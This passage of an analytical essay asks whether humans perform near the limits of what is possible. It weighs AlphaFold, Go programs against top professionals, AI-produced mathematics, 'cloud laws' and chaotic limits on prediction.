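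DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 then entered the 2020 round of a competition in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. John Jumper and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that its typical error in placing the backbone of the chain was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

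AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had already worked out. It predicts a protein's shape by combining what it learned with a comparison of related proteins in other species, without searching through the possible shapes. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. A biologist can understand this principle and apply it to a few positions, but nobody can compare thousands of sequences at once and combine the result with the patterns in 170,000 structures.

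AlphaFold's success is compatible with the proofs of hardness, which cover the worst cases. Evolution has kept proteins that fold reliably, so natural proteins are probably much easier than the worst case. AlphaFold also doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, and its accuracy dropped sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives.

AlphaFold 2 left several related problems open. It predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it. Many proteins switch between shapes or have long stretches with no fixed shape, and a single predicted structure describes those poorly. AlphaFold 2 was also unreliable at predicting how changing one amino acid would affect a protein's stability. Naam was therefore wrong to treat this example as out of reach, but only for predicting the final shape, the part many people cared about most.

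AlphaFold's result is stronger evidence against the ceiling argument than the retinal photographs are, because the other teams in the competition were specialists who could use any computer program they liked. Their typical error was nearly three times AlphaFold's.

However, people can do better at protein folding than the number of possible shapes suggests. Foldit is a computer game that shows a protein as a three-dimensional picture and scores players on how well they fold it. In 2011 Firas Khatib and colleagues reported that Foldit players had produced a model of a viral protein good enough for researchers to work out its structure, after many other attempts had failed. With a picture and a score, amateurs could contribute. The route experiments also provide a picture, which may be part of why people do so well in them.

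### How far Go players thought they were from perfect

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points, each trying to surround more territory. A weaker player can start with extra stones, so players measure differences in skill in stones. Professionals used to ask how many stones they would need for an even game against the "God of Go", an imaginary perfect player. Nobody has solved the full game, so their answers were guesses.

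Arbital quotes a remark that players had thought they were "one or two stones below God" but changed this to three or four after playing AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It names neither the speaker nor a source. Go Magic's *The Twilight of the Gods* says most professionals thought a top player would need two stones against a perfect player. It attributes the same answer to Lee Sedol and to Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the twentieth century, but doesn't cite an interview with either. In the European Go Federation's *AlphaGo and the future of go*, a leading European player says he had thought top professionals were not far from perfect play, "but I was clearly wrong". The belief that top professionals were close to perfect play therefore seems to have been common, but the exact figures are hearsay.

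AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, and a year later it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player. According to Sixth Tone (2017), Ke said afterward that the program had played more like a human the year before but was now "playing more like a god of Go". In January 2018 Fine Art, a program made by the Chinese company Tencent, gave professionals a two-stone handicap and won 30 of 34 games, according to the International Go Federation's *Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones handicap*. Ke lost to it in 77 moves. Fine Art presumably did not play perfectly either, so two stones was too low an estimate of the gap between most professionals of the time and perfect play.

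The gap between programs looked larger still. Okun reported from a 2017 summit in China that David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, claimed its newest version was three stones stronger than the one that beat Lee. Silver warned that a three-stone advantage over another program might not carry over to games against people. One reason, professionals suggested, was that AlphaGo played safe when it was ahead, so a version with a three-stone start might give its opponent plenty of chances to catch up.

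By 2026 some analysts thought that even the best players might need a six-stone handicap against the strongest Go programs. In July the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo, one of those programs, two games to one with a two-stone handicap. He lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he had never beaten a program of similar strength in practice, even with two stones. He said afterwards that he still couldn't claim to beat KataGo consistently with that handicap.

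The conditions favoured Shin. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game, plus 30 seconds a move after that, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while he thought. Shin also remarked that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind, whereas a human giving a handicap would. The match therefore suggests how many stones Shin needs against this program at this speed, but not how far either of them is from perfect play.

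Two extra stones are worth about 18 points, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. That is 5 per cent of the points on the board, about the same as the gap in the route experiments with 30 dots. This could support the ceiling argument, because the professionals were wrong by only a few stones, or count against it, because the best human player in the world needed an 18-point start to have any real chance.

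Go professionals learned from each other and played each other, so an error they all made put none of them at a disadvantage. Tournament results could show who was the best human, but not that every human was avoiding a good move. In The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017), the professional Xu Ying recalls that teachers never allowed children to play early at the 3-3 point, a spot near the corner. AlphaGo did play there early, and professionals began to copy it. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a move that Google DeepMind says had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and the move helped it win.

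### Mathematics without a near answer

Answers to open mathematical questions are all or nothing, so people's gap on an unsolved one has no sensible percentage.

The Jacobian conjecture, which Smith says an AI model has disproved, shows what an answer can look like. It concerns rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. For example, one such rule turns (x, y) into (x + y², y). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the rule stretches or shrinks small areas, is 1 everywhere. Another rule of the same type, which turns (u, v) into (u − v², v), undoes it. The conjecture was that such an undoing rule exists whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere.

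A counterexample would be a rule with a constant determinant that sends two different inputs to the same output, because nobody can undo such a rule. Finding one could take decades, but a computer can check one by working out the determinant and applying the rule to the two inputs. In his Noahpinion essay, Smith treats the disproof as settled and says that Terence Tao used AI to help him understand it, but doesn't say who checked it. Other mathematicians can at least test the claim without trusting the AI or the company behind it.

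Longer results are harder to check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Even with a Lean proof, a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. It is therefore too early to count all 722 as new mathematics.

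Smith also writes that solving Erdős problems, the hundreds of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, is now "almost child's play" for the best models. But in the official run of the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, AI solved only 2 of 68 problems, about 3 per cent. These claims could both be true, because people hear about the problems that AI solves and rarely about the ones it tries and fails to solve.

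Solving two of 68 open problems would still be impressive if mathematicians had tried hard at both and failed, but some of these problems had probably received little attention. Open problems are also a biased sample, in the opposite direction from the dots. People haven't solved them, so any success by a machine looks superhuman. A fair estimate of how far people are from the limits of mathematics would have to include the theorems that people proved easily.

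### Smith's cloud laws

Smith uses the term "cloud laws" for regularities that technology could exploit but that are too diffuse and complex for one person to grasp or explain. A law of physics such as Newton's fits on one line, but a cloud law might need millions of numbers to state and have no useful summary.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose 1,000 independent measurements of the body each differ, on average, by a tenth of a standard deviation between people who will get a disease and people who won't. If the two groups are equally large, someone who looks at one measurement will classify 52 per cent of people correctly, compared with 55 per cent for someone who combines seven and 94 per cent for someone who combines all 1,000.

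A short list of signs would not help a doctor much here, and there would be no single discovery to publish. Learning the pattern would also take a lot of data. A researcher would need about 1,600 people from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in just one measurement at the usual standard of statistical significance. Real measurements share some of the same information, so combining them would usually help less than in this model.

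Smith's main example is language, which AI models learned to use though no one had written down its rules. He guesses that economics, sociology and politics may follow similar regularities, and perhaps plasma, turbulent air and some unusual materials.

Language fits his definition badly, though. Fluent speakers follow its regularities without effort but can't state them. Cunningham calls this tacit knowledge. He argues that a model that learns to predict people's judgements has in effect absorbed what they know but can't explain, and that an engineer can then use it in ways those people could not. That would be useful, but it doesn't show that the world contains patterns nobody can sense.

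Another of Cunningham's mechanisms, closer to what Smith has in mind, is that people and machines can draw different conclusions from the same observations because they start out expecting different patterns. If people had recorded the positions of the planets without noticing any cycles, a machine trained to predict the records might find them. Cunningham says he knows of no clear case of a language model outdoing people in this way. AlphaFold is a better example, although it had to learn from protein structures that people had spent decades measuring.

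### What the unseen problems might contain

Some problems that people can't solve may have no usable solution. Suppose the error in a weather measurement doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error is 100 times as large as it was at the start. The forecast is then good for about 13 days. Measurements 100 times more accurate would extend that to about 27 days, and measurements 10,000 times more accurate would extend it to about 40. A more intelligent forecaster with the same measurements could not make useful forecasts beyond the limit. If politics or share prices behave like this, much of the error in predicting them can't be removed, and there may be no undiscovered law that predicts them.

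Sotala accepts that such limits exist but points out that they don't imply that people are close to them. The 13-day limit would be the same even if people could forecast only three days ahead. A chaotic system can also have predictable averages. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but we can easily predict that July will be warmer than January.

Gwern adds that people can sometimes change a problem they can't solve. He quotes Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of the mathematician John von Neumann, who hoped we would predict every stable process and control every unstable one. Dyson thought this hope had failed for the weather, because a small push to a chaotic system usually leads to more chaos rather than the intended result. Control may work better for a machine that people designed than for the atmosphere.

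Another objection is that people can learn to use a signal once a machine has found it. The ophthalmologists in Delavari's study learned to see what they had missed, and Go players have learned from AI on a larger scale. In his second game against KataGo, Shin followed a complicated opening sequence from the AlphaGo era for more than 50 moves without a mistake. This settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo fewer chances to complicate the game. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, thought that even with three stones, a human who hadn't spent ten years learning from AI would have found it difficult.

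People may also be too quick to decide that a task is beyond them. Gwern includes working out where a photograph was taken among his examples of problems that people can't or won't solve. He wrote that he couldn't imagine anyone beating a program called PlaNet at this, "or even trying". But PlaNet's designers had tested it against ten well-travelled people, who won 22 of the 50 rounds. Guessing locations has since become a competitive game, and its best players memorise details such as road markings and bollard shapes.

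This objection works when someone can describe the signal or learn it through practice. It fails for cloud laws by definition, and mostly fails for proteins, because biologists can use AlphaFold's predictions but can't make them by eye. There, the ceiling argument holds only if we count the person and the tool together. Go players could learn from AlphaGo, but they needed years to absorb what they saw in its play, and whoever had the program in the meantime had the advantage.

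The hardest objection to answer is that we can't infer from a few striking cases how many more there are or how useful they would be. Predicting a patient's sex from a retinal photograph is almost useless to a doctor, while predicting a protein's structure can save a laboratory months of work. Journalists and researchers also tend to report the surprising successes. If someone trained networks to look for 1,000 hidden signals in medical images and found three, we would probably hear only about those three.

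Older research hints that people often fall short of the best possible performance in ordinary work. Cunningham notes that since the 1950s psychologists have found that simple statistical formulas, using only a few facts about each case, make better clinical judgements than experts do. The experts could see every fact the formulas used, yet their judgements were some way from the best possible. This was a routine part of their job, and they had no answer key to check their judgements against.
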